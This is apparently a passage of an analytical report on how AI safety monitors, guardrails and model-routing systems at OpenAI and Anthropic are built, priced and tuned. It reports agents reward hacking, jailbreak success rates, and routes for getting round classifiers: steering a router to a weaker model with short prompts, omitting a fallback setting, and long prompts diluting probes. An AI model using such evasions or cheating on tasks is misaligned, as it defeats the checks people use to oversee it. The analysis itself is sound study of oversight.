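The vLLM project's roadmap treats safety as a hard constraint. For a planned limit on how many tokens a session can use, the project requires safety rules to take priority over cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model favors this kind of rule when an employer can't separate two tasks. The rules prevent a cost target from overriding an existing safety check, but they don't give anyone a reason to measure whether the check works.

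### Safety and side tasks without a separate model

A router that reads text can work with any company's model. Developers who run the model themselves can read its activations instead, which removes the need for separate classifiers. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) tested this for safety and sentiment classification in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*. "BERTology" is research on what the layers of BERT, an early language model, represent. This research found that different layers carry different information, so Meyoyan and Del Corro built probes that read every layer.

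The probes work in two stages. The first combines the activations of all tokens within each layer into one summary, and the second combines the layer summaries. A linear classifier then assigns a label. The simplest version takes an average or a maximum at each stage. The next, called scoring attention, learns how much weight each token or layer deserves:

s(i) = tanh(w · x(i))

a(i) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(N)))

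summary = a(1) × x(1) + … + a(N) × x(N)

Here x(i) represents the activations of token or layer i, w represents the learned weights, and N is the number of items to combine. The largest version adds 35 million parameters and uses multi-head self-attention, which compares tokens with one another before combining them.

Meyoyan and Del Corro attached the probes to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. For safety, they used ToxicChat, which has about 10,000 real user prompts, and WildGuardMix, which has about 89,000 examples, some of them jailbreaks. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100. The time and memory figures include Llama, which on its own takes 26 milliseconds and uses 6.5 gigabytes.

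| Classifier | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on other data | WildGuardMix | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling probe | 73.5 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Scoring-attention probe | 80.5 | 64.8 | 86.0 | 31 ms | 6.7 GB |
| Self-attention probe | 84.5 | 72.9 | 88.6 | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5, separate model | 82.2 | – | – | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| WildGuard, separate model | – | 70.8 | 88.9 | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |

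The best probe matched the separate models with less than half the total delay and, compared with WildGuard, a third of the memory. On two larger models, it scored 86.2 and 83.8 on ToxicChat. It still added 14 milliseconds to Llama's response, making it 52% slower, although the probe has only about 1% as many parameters as Llama. The slowdown is this large partly because Llama wrote only one token per prompt in this test. The same delay would be a much smaller share of the time needed to write an answer of normal length.

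Long prompts could be a problem for the scoring-attention probe. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no token can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. A harmful 20-token passage can get at most 24% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt, and 1.5% in a 10,000-token prompt. The same dilution made Google's attention probe miss long attacks. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed their probes on prompts of at most 512 tokens. They warn that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm, and that a separate safety model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

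The self-attention design correctly classified the sentiment of 95% of film reviews and the emotion in 88% of texts, about the same accuracy as specialized models. A company might therefore pay for activation-reading software to find dissatisfied customers, and a safety probe could use the same software.

Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internals, makes a similar case for using probes in training and testing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies agents that cheat on a task to earn a reward, for example by copying a remembered solution. In tests of three open models on three benchmarks, Goodfire found such cheating in 50% to 96% of runs. It calls using a second language model as a judge "slow and prohibitively expensive" and says its own probes are efficient enough for real-time use. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this comparison, but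 Meyoyan and Del Corro's timings make a large saving plausible.

At such high rates of cheating, a cascade would save little because an accurate probe would pass at least half of all runs to the judge. Most of the savings would have to come from letting the probe act without the judge. Goodfire also suggests using the probes to pause runs and to find broken tasks before training continues. Developers would have a commercial reason to pay for this, since a model that learns to cheat is also a worse product.

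### When a blocking check pays for itself

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, developers can attach checks called guardrails to an agent. A guardrail is often a cheap model that screens requests to an expensive one. OpenAI gives the example of a guardrail that stops people from using an agent for their math homework. Developers can use guardrails in this way to save money, or they can use them to prevent harm.

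A blocking guardrail finishes before the main agent starts, while a parallel guardrail runs at the same time as the agent. Input guardrails run in parallel by default. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. To keep an agent from acting before a parallel check finishes, developers can require a person's approval for sensitive actions, such as canceling an order.

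Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens and the answer has 2,000. At the Anthropic prices given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 would charge 16 cents. A check by Claude Haiku 5.5 that reads the whole request and writes a 20-token verdict costs about 0.1 cents. If b is the share of requests that the check blocks, a blocking check pays for itself when

b × 16 > 0.101, or b > 0.63%

Now suppose the check takes half a second. With a parallel check, Fable will have processed the prompt and written perhaps 50 tokens by then, at a cost of 8.2 cents, so canceling saves only 7.8 cents. For 1,000 requests, the savings after paying for the check are:

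| Share blocked | Blocking check | Parallel check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −$0.93 | −$0.97 |
| 1% | $0.59 | −$0.23 |
| 2% | $2.19 | $0.55 |
| 10% | $14.99 | $6.79 |

At 2%, a blocking check saves $1.64 more than a parallel check, but it delays 980 legitimate requests by half a second each, or 490 seconds in total. On cost alone, the blocking check is better only if the company values a customer's waiting time at less than a third of a cent per second, or about $12 an hour.

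These figures assume that Fable would have written a full answer to every blocked request. If it would have refused in 50 tokens anyway, a blocking check saves 8.2 cents per blocked request, which raises the break-even share to about 1.2%, and a parallel check saves nothing. Long agent tasks lower the break-even share, to 0.02% if a blocked request would have led to $5 of work.

The 0.05% in the table is the share of traffic that Anthropic's production classifiers flagged. A check that blocks that share of requests would have to cost less than 0.008 cents per ordinary chat request to pay for itself. A probe might be that cheap, but a separate language model at Haiku's price would not be. A homework filter could easily block 2% of requests. A team that had to justify its guardrail by the tokens it saved would do better to screen for common unwanted requests, such as homework, than for rare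 dangerous ones.

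## OpenAI's model routing in ChatGPT and Codex

The router that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in August 2025 decided which model ran, whereas a developer's guardrail usually decides whether an expensive model runs at all. Within two months OpenAI was also using the router to handle conversations with people in distress, so a single component served both product and safety goals. OpenAI has since dismantled most of the router, and readers can trace the safety function through each change in the company's dated release notes.

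### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released the router with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it chose between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, which reasoned at length before replying. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools such as web search, and instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

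OpenAI presented these changes as a way to simplify ChatGPT and improve its answers. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling the previous menu of models a "very confusing mess".

The router's choice of model affected both cost and safety, though neither is on OpenAI's list of training signals for the router. In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of requests about non-violent crime, and gpt-5-thinking to 0.5%. For violence, the figures were 5.2% and 0.1%. If the router had split the non-violent crime prompts evenly between the models, about 3.6% would have succeeded. OpenAI hasn't published how the router divided such prompts, and an attacker could have kept a request short and simple to make the router more likely to choose gpt-5-main, the fast model.

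The route may also have determined which other safeguards applied. As a precaution, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the extra protections its policy requires for such models.

### Why analysts saw a way to cut costs

Within a week of GPT-5's launch, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* that the router was the real product. It could send a trivial question, such as why the sky is blue, to a mini model without tools or reasoning, for about the cost of a web search. They also expected the router to bring in revenue. If it learned to estimate the commercial value of a question, ChatGPT could spend $50 of computation on finding someone a lawyer and collect a fee for the referral. They based this forecast on the product's design, Altman's public remarks and OpenAI's hiring of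 an executive who had helped Facebook make money from its users, and they had no figures for OpenAI's costs.

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist Goldman interviewed, gave another economic reason for routing. It lets a company keep using older models for questions whose answers rarely change, instead of discarding models that were expensive to train.

Early usage figures point toward higher costs. Altman said soon after the launch that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. If a reasoned answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, an increase in its share of all answers from 1% to 7% would raise the average cost per answer by about half. The router may still have saved money compared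 with giving everyone a reasoning model, but OpenAI has never published its cost per answer. The claim that OpenAI built the router to cut costs is therefore an inference, and it is not well supported for the router's first months.

Many users disliked the router because it took away their choice of model, and some had grown attached to GPT-4o, the previous default. OpenAI fixed faults in the routing and raised usage limits. By August 12 it had also restored GPT-4o for paying users and let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

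### Safety routing, one message at a time

In late September, ChatGPT users noticed that a model they hadn't chosen was answering some of their messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers' anger at losing their preferred model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model, or to a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care with them. He said that the routing was done message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

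Some of the complaints were about harmless messages. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) used an AI model to help examine 48 of a user's exchanges with ChatGPT. The technical records showed an "auto-switcher" passing some messages to a model named gpt-5-chat-safety. GPT-5 answered a plain request to condense the last reply, but the safety model answered when the user made the same request with a word of praise and a pet name for ChatGPT.

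This is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happened, since the data come from one user and earlier messages may have influenced the switch. It does suggest that the rule also affected people who were not in acute distress. The records also suggest that safety routing used the same switching software as ordinary routing, and OpenAI confirmed on October 3 that it had been using its real-time router for safety routing.

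Routing by difficulty saves money by sending easy messages to the cheaper model. The September rule added cost because it could send a message such as "I haven't slept since she left" to the expensive reasoning model, even though the message is short and easy to answer. Almost all the extra cost came from such messages, because the router could send hard ones to the reasoning model without the rule.

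Switching models mid-conversation is also expensive, because a prompt cache works only for the model that produced it. If a conversation is 10,000 tokens long and the new message adds 20, the current model can reuse nearly all its earlier work, but a different model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. At OpenAI's developer discount for reused text, reading the conversation then costs about ten times as much, not counting the reasoning model's output.

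Under Elkan's rule, this added cost gives the company a reason to flag fewer messages. If OpenAI trained the safety rule on the same records as the rest of the router, every user who switched back to GPT-4o would also have trained it to flag fewer messages. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trained the rule this way.

The company also had a reason to look for a cheaper model, and GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, soon became an option. On October 3, OpenAI announced that it had trained Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognize and respond to distress. It said Instant now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model, so the router would send them to Instant when the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI said the change was meant to get people help faster and did not mention cost.

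The announcement contained no test results. The August system card had offered some indirect support in its scores for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast model gpt-5-main 0.052 and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040. Moving a user from GPT-4o to the fast model therefore brought almost nine-tenths of the improvement of moving them to the reasoning model. But sycophancy is only one of the ways a model can fail a person in distress, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it was still developing reliable tests for emotional dependency and distress.

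### The end of automatic switching

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription, to a reasoning model. They would now get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI said in its release notes that the change was meant to maximize choice, and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder, summarizing WIRED's report, adds that slow answers had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, according to a source familiar with the matter. It also cites the cost of sending more requests to reasoning models. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, attributes the change to cost, but the reporting has an inside source only for the effect on daily use.

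The Decoder reports that with this change, OpenAI also stopped forwarding distressed users' messages on these plans. OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks. The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, since the router had been sending such messages to an Instant model since October, and everyone on these plans now got an Instant model by default.

A less visible but possibly more important effect was that hard requests no longer went to a reasoning model automatically. In August, the reasoning model had resisted jailbreaks far better than the fast one. GPT-5.2 Instant may have closed some of that gap, but OpenAI's notice doesn't discuss it. This is the clearest case in ChatGPT of a change apparently made for speed, and perhaps cost, that also changed safety coverage.

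Paying customers kept the router, but OpenAI adjusted how long their models reasoned. On January 10, 2026, it reduced reasoning time for the Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the Extended setting's reasoning time by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI credits reasoning with helping models follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them, so less reasoning could make a model less safe. There is no evidence that it did in this case, but OpenAI's notice about the changes covers only speed and answer quality.

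Automatic switching then became optional for paying users. In March, OpenAI moved it into a settings menu, and the simpler model menu introduced in June still let people turn it off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol began to handle both quick replies and long reasoning in August for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan. This reduced the need for a router between two models. On September 14, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning on both plans but wrote that ChatGPT could still switch models for safety. Business customers kept a setting for automatic reasoning.

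| Date | Hard requests | Sensitive messages |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Router can choose a reasoning model | No special rule announced |
| September 2025 | Same | Router can choose a reasoning model or GPT-5 |
| October 2025 | Same | Router chooses GPT-5 Instant, unless the user has selected a reasoning model |
| December 2025, Free and Go | User has to select reasoning | Special routing reportedly ends |
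| September 2026, Plus and Pro | User has to select reasoning | ChatGPT can still switch for safety |

OpenAI thus ended safety routing along with the rest of the router on the cheaper plans, but kept it on the more expensive plans after removing the rest. By September 2026 at the latest, OpenAI could run safety routing without the rest of the router. If it could already do so in December 2025, it had no technical need to end safety routing for free users.

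In October, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated that ChatGPT could switch automatically for safety. By November, OpenAI had removed the whole paragraph, including the part about hard requests, though that may have been routine editing. OpenAI hasn't named the model that takes over. GPT-6 Sol now powers every level from Instant to Extra High, so a safety switch might just give the same model more time to reason. That would probably cost less than changing models, because the same model might be able to reuse its stored work on the conversation.

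### Sensitive topics and advertising

Recognizing sensitive conversations also has a commercial use. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans. It doesn't show them in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to users it predicts are under 18. A month earlier, it had introduced a model that predicts users' ages, so it could apply safeguards for teenagers.

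Age prediction therefore appears to serve both safety and advertising. It keeps ads away from children, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to maintain it. But OpenAI loses part of its ad audience whenever it misclassifies an adult as a teenager, so it also has a financial incentive to flag fewer users. The same incentives apply to a classifier for mental health topics, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its advertising system and its safety routing share one.

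### Restrictions on whole accounts

ChatGPT can also move an entire account to a weaker model. In the summer of 2026, a Pro subscriber posted a log in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. The log showed that GPT-5.5 mini had answered a request for GPT-5.6 Pro. Another user complained that ChatGPT still displayed the stronger model's name. OpenAI replied in the thread that it may temporarily limit access to some models because of "account activity", even for paying customers, and that it couldn't give details of the checks.

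OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues* lists usage limits and possible violations of the terms of service among the reasons for access problems. In July, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant Mini the fallback model for people who had reached their usage limit. If the forum reports are right, OpenAI also used this cheap model for accounts that looked suspicious. A customer who gets it can't easily tell whether OpenAI is rationing computation or guarding against misuse.

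### Cyber flags in Codex

In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the danger comes from what the model can do, so OpenAI responded to flags by switching to a less capable model. ChatGPT's safety routing switched to a more careful one instead. Anthropic also switches some flagged requests to a less capable version of Claude.

OpenAI introduced these safeguards after GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, became its first model rated High for cybersecurity. A High rating means a model could remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* describes the system as it stood in April. The model refused plainly malicious requests. Classifiers also monitored the conversation, and if they detected suspicious cyber activity, Codex sent the request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. The user saw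 a notice, and the logs recorded which model had answered.

After repeated flags, Codex could reroute every request from an account until OpenAI lifted the restriction or the user joined Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for verified security professionals.

Developers reported dozens of false positives. Vaughan lists login code, network protocols and browser cookies among the common triggers, and mentions one person who was flagged while rearranging a user interface. OpenAI's representatives replied that the reports would help them tune the classifier. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from these complaints, but even a low rate can affect heavy users of an agent. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000, a developer who sends 500 requests a day has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag that day.

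OpenAI chose GPT-5.2 to receive rerouted requests because it was less dangerous, and cost doesn't seem to have been the motive. Vaughan reports that rerouted requests took longer. OpenAI also had to keep an older model running to receive them, which is the practice You described, though OpenAI did it for safety. On June 12, OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT. By the end of the month it was using a different procedure for GPT-5.6 in Codex, though no source connects the two changes.

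### Extra checks and a faster model

Under rules that OpenAI described in late June 2026, Codex paused its response to a flagged GPT-5.6 request while an automated system checked it further, instead of moving the request to another model as it had before. The user saw a message about the delay. If the answer passed, it continued. Otherwise, the user was told that OpenAI couldn't show the content. The rules covered risky requests in both biology and cybersecurity, and they applied to developers who used the models through OpenAI's API. OpenAI planned to extend them to ChatGPT.

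If a person made many risky requests, OpenAI might still temporarily check everything sent from their account to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, the two more capable models in the family, including requests unrelated to biology or hacking. Once ChatGPT had the same system, activity in either ChatGPT or Codex could slow down the person's use of the other.

A false positive does less harm under the new procedure, because a harmless user waits but still gets the capable model's answer. In the earlier example of Elkan's rule, a false positive cost 1 unit and the threshold was 1%. If the wait costs the user only 0.1 units and the extra check costs the company another 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.2%. OpenAI could then check requests whose risk was too low to justify switching to a weaker model. The 0.2% figure assumes that the second check catches all the harm, which no classifier does.

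Users who didn't want to wait could sometimes retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI stressed that this was optional and that Codex would not use the control to switch models silently. A retry probably saves OpenAI money, because Luna is the cheapest model in the family and doesn't use the extra check. In April, Vaughan had similarly advised developers who were wrongly flagged to use GPT-5.4 mini because it was less likely to trigger the classifiers.

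OpenAI has since added stricter API rules for specialized models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, current in late November 2026, applies to models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access, and requests return an error. If a developer gives each customer a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the customer concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the developer's whole organization. Identifiers thus help OpenAI find misuse and keep the rest of the organization as a customer.

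For organizations whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI can also block individual requests, even partway through a reply, presumably because it can't examine them later. It also advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cyber actions to block those actions when no review is available. Microsoft's Azure content filter instead lets requests through when filtering is unavailable.

| Date | Product and models | What happens after a flag |
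|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Codex, models more capable than GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 answers and the user sees a notice. Repeated flags can reroute the whole account. |
| Late June 2026 | Codex and API, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | The answer waits for another check. Users may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna. |
| Late November 2026 | API, models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity | OpenAI may return an error or temporarily withdraw access. |

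The exemption for Luna became more important in August, when OpenAI made Luna the default ChatGPT model for Free and Go users and removed their limit on text chats. The help page from November mentions additional checks for GPT-5.6 without distinguishing between the models. But if the June exemption still applies, ordinary chats on the free plan don't get the extra check, because OpenAI chose a cheap model for them. Free Codex users get Terra, so the check does cover them.

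That may be reasonable, since a less capable model gives an attacker less help, and OpenAI notes that its other safeguards still apply. The argument depends on Luna staying below the capability level OpenAI considers dangerous. Cheap models improve quickly, so OpenAI would have to retest that assumption each time it replaced the default model.

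## Claude's switch to a less capable model when a request is flagged

Anthropic introduced a rerouting system for Claude in June 2026, as OpenAI moved away from rerouting flagged requests in Codex. The system launched with Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model Anthropic had offered to the general public, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus series can answer instead, which Anthropic calls fallback.

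Opus is cheaper than Fable, but whether fallback saves Anthropic money depends on how the customer pays and which classifier flagged the request.

### From a flag to an answer

Classifiers check every request to Fable and can also stop a reply partway through. They examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged conversation in Claude's apps switches to Opus and stays there until the user switches back. The user sees a notice, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

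By default, developers who use Claude through the API get a refusal when a request is flagged. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how to request an automatic retry instead, either on the model Anthropic recommends for that type of request or on up to three models the developer chooses. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal. An overload on Fable itself doesn't trigger a fallback, so under these rules Anthropic can't use the system to move customers to a cheaper model at busy times.

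The main classifiers cover cyberattacks, biology, distillation and the development of rival frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first hid the frontier-development safeguard from users, then apologized and made it visible. By late 2026, the response to a flag depended on both the model and the subject:

| Model requested | Cyberattacks | Biology | Frontier model development | Distillation |
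|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model in the apps; no recommended fallback in the API |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Anthropic seems to have chosen these targets by capability. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is worse than Fable at long biological research tasks, so it can safely answer most of the questions that Fable can't. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, and Anthropic gave it a biology classifier similar to Fable's. Opus 5 has its own restrictions on cyberattack requests, so those go to the older Opus 4.8.

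Anthropic's cheaper models have classifiers too. Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5. For Haiku 5.5, the API doesn't handle the retry, so developers have to either use Anthropic's software library, which can retry automatically, or write their own code.

### Who pays for a refusal

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had produced any output (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). By September, it was charging its usual rates for these requests if they were blocked under biology, distillation or frontier model development, but not if they were blocked under cyberattacks or general harms. If a classifier stops a reply after it has begun, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

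Anthropic says the charges are meant to deter attackers. An attacker can use a program to send thousands of versions of a forbidden request to find one that gets through, which would cost nothing if refusals were free. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked prompts now cost $160 if each is 2,000 tokens long, or $8,000 if each is 100,000. A criminal gang or a government could afford either amount, so the charge probably deters only casual attackers. Refused requests also count against a customer's rate limits in every category, which may slow a well-funded attacker more than the price does.

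Anthropic charges only in the categories where it measures few false positives. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives, in the discussion of cyber safeguards, as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Fable's biology classifier is meant to block a lot of legitimate research, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. If Anthropic uses the same definition for billing, a vaccine researcher's blocked request counts as a correct flag, and the researcher pays. Many well-meaning people could then be charged even if the false-positive rate is low.

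Still, Anthropic does not charge for refusals in cybersecurity, where it warns Fable users to expect high fallback rates. A company that wanted to profit from refusals would charge for those first.

The difference is large for long requests. Suppose a customer sends Fable 5.2 a request with 100,000 input tokens, none of them cached, and would get an answer of 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an ordinary answer costs 88 cents. For the Opus model, assume prices of $5 and $25. If the classifier blocks the request before any output, the customer pays:

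| | Cyberattacks (free category) | Biology (charged category) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable's refusal | 0 cents | 80 cents |
| Opus's answer | 55 cents | 55 cents |
| Total with fallback | 55 cents | $1.35 |
| Total without fallback | 0 cents | 80 cents |

The biologist and the security engineer both get an answer from a weaker model. The biologist pays 53% more than Fable's own answer would have cost, while the security engineer pays less.

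The charge for a refusal depends on when the request is blocked as well as on its subject. If the cyber classifier flags the security engineer's request before Fable writes anything, the refusal is free, but if Fable has already written 500 tokens, it costs 82 cents. The rules therefore give Anthropic a financial reason to detect cyberattacks late, although an early block is safer. There is no sign that the company has acted on this incentive.

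When a developer asks for the whole reply at once, Anthropic discards what Fable had already written and Opus, the fallback model, starts again. The customer pays for both the discarded text and the new reply. If the developer receives the reply piece by piece instead, Opus continues from Fable's text.

### The cache credit and sticky routing

Switching models wastes the prompt cache, as it does in ChatGPT. According to Bricken and colleagues, storing text in the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price. If the 100,000 tokens had been in Fable's cache, processing them on Opus after the switch would cost 62.5 cents at the assumed price, compared with 5 cents if the conversation had been on Opus all along.

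Anthropic refunds the difference of 57.5 cents through what it calls fallback credit. The API applies the credit automatically when it handles the retry. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* sets out the procedure for developers who program the retry themselves. Each refusal comes with a token valid for five minutes, and the second request has to match the first exactly in everything that shapes the prompt. Opus still has to process the whole conversation, so Anthropic bears the computing cost. Anthropic gives no credit for refusals by Haiku 5.5.

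For about an hour after the less capable model answers a flagged request, the API sends later messages in that conversation straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. Without it, the next message would go to Fable again, and the classifier would probably block it because the flagged text is still in the conversation. The API stores a hash (a short code computed from the text) of the start of the conversation, not the text itself.

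Without the switch, ten more messages in the biology example could add $8 in charges for refusals. In categories where refusals are free, the switch saves the customer only time, while Anthropic avoids running checks, and perhaps Fable itself, on requests that would be refused. The drawback is that harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model.

Sticky routing adds little protection against misuse, because it applies only to requests that include the fallback setting. An attacker can leave out that setting and try Fable again. By contrast, when OpenAI rerouted a whole Codex account after repeated flags, the user couldn't opt out.

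### Does fallback save Anthropic money?

The answer depends partly on whether Fable has already processed the prompt when a classifier blocks it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says flagged prompts never reach Fable. Anthropic calls the classifiers separate AI systems, but it also calls them an extension of its earlier work. Its production classifier for Sonnet 4.5 included a probe on Claude's own activations, and such a probe can't give a score until Claude has processed the text.

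To see the effect, suppose that computation costs Anthropic half of what it charges for each model, and ignore the cost of the classifiers. For the request in the example, in cents:

| | Customer pays | Computation | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers normally | 88 | 44 | 44 |
| Free category, blocked before Fable processes the prompt | 55 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Free category, blocked afterward | 55 | 67.5 | −12.5 |
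| Charged category, blocked before Fable processes the prompt | 135 | 27.5 | 107.5 |
| Charged category, blocked afterward | 135 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

In a free category, Anthropic earns less from a fallback than from a normal answer, even when the fallback needs less computation. If the developer hasn't set up a fallback, Anthropic earns nothing. In a charged category, it earns more than from a normal answer because the customer pays twice. Other assumptions about cost would change the amounts. When the prompt is long and the answer short, a free block after Fable has processed the prompt takes more computation than a normal answer, because Opus has to process the prompt again.

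Customers on a fixed monthly subscription pay the same whichever model answers, so a switch affects only Anthropic's computing costs. An early block saves 16.5 cents, and a late one adds 23.5 cents. The savings are larger over a whole conversation because it stays on Opus after the switch. But after early July, most subscribers had to buy credits to use Fable 5, so for them too, a switch to Opus would often have reduced Anthropic's revenue.

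Fallback is therefore a poor way to save money, and it also annoys customers and creates extra work for developers. In the charged categories, however, a harmless request that the classifier flags brings in extra revenue, which weakens the financial incentive to fix the classifier. Anthropic's rule of charging only where false positives are rare limits this problem, but customers can't check that the company follows it because the company doesn't publish its false positive rates.

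### A wide safety margin

At launch, Anthropic deliberately tuned the classifiers to flag too much. Its early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes production jailbreak classifiers that flagged 0.05% of traffic. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects, but Fable's classifiers were clearly much more cautious.

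Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the idea as a safety margin. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as requests to find flaws in software, and requests that have only a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets slightly past the classifiers still reaches only requests that are unlikely to do harm.

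This is consistent with Elkan's rule. With a weight of 1 for a false positive and 99 for a missed harm, the threshold was 1%. Suppose an answer from Opus reduces the weight of a false positive to 0.2, while a more capable model raises the weight of a missed harm to 990. The threshold then falls to about 0.02%. Anthropic fixed the share of refusals in advance when it tested its earlier jailbreak classifiers, but with Fable it let refusals rise along with the danger.

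The blogger thezvi defends the cautious setting in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that customers couldn't realistically have had Fable with a fallback rate of 1% instead of 5%, and that without cautious classifiers they would have had Opus for every request. This argument is persuasive for most customers, who lost little and could still choose Opus. It is less persuasive for biologists, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus at launch and later charged for the blocked ones.

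The margin seemed to make Fable harder to misuse. Anthropic reports that an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. An outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 published jailbreak techniques.

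Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored Fable on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

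Anthropic says the technique hadn't exposed anything dangerous. It reports that Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The company has an interest in playing down the incident. But if its account is right, it changed what the classifier looks for in response to government pressure while the product was off the market, not because it had found a new danger. That fits part of the displacement hypothesis, since something other than harm shaped the monitor, but the monitor became stricter, not looser.

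### What independent testers found

A low average can hide high rates for particular kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from groups that tested Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
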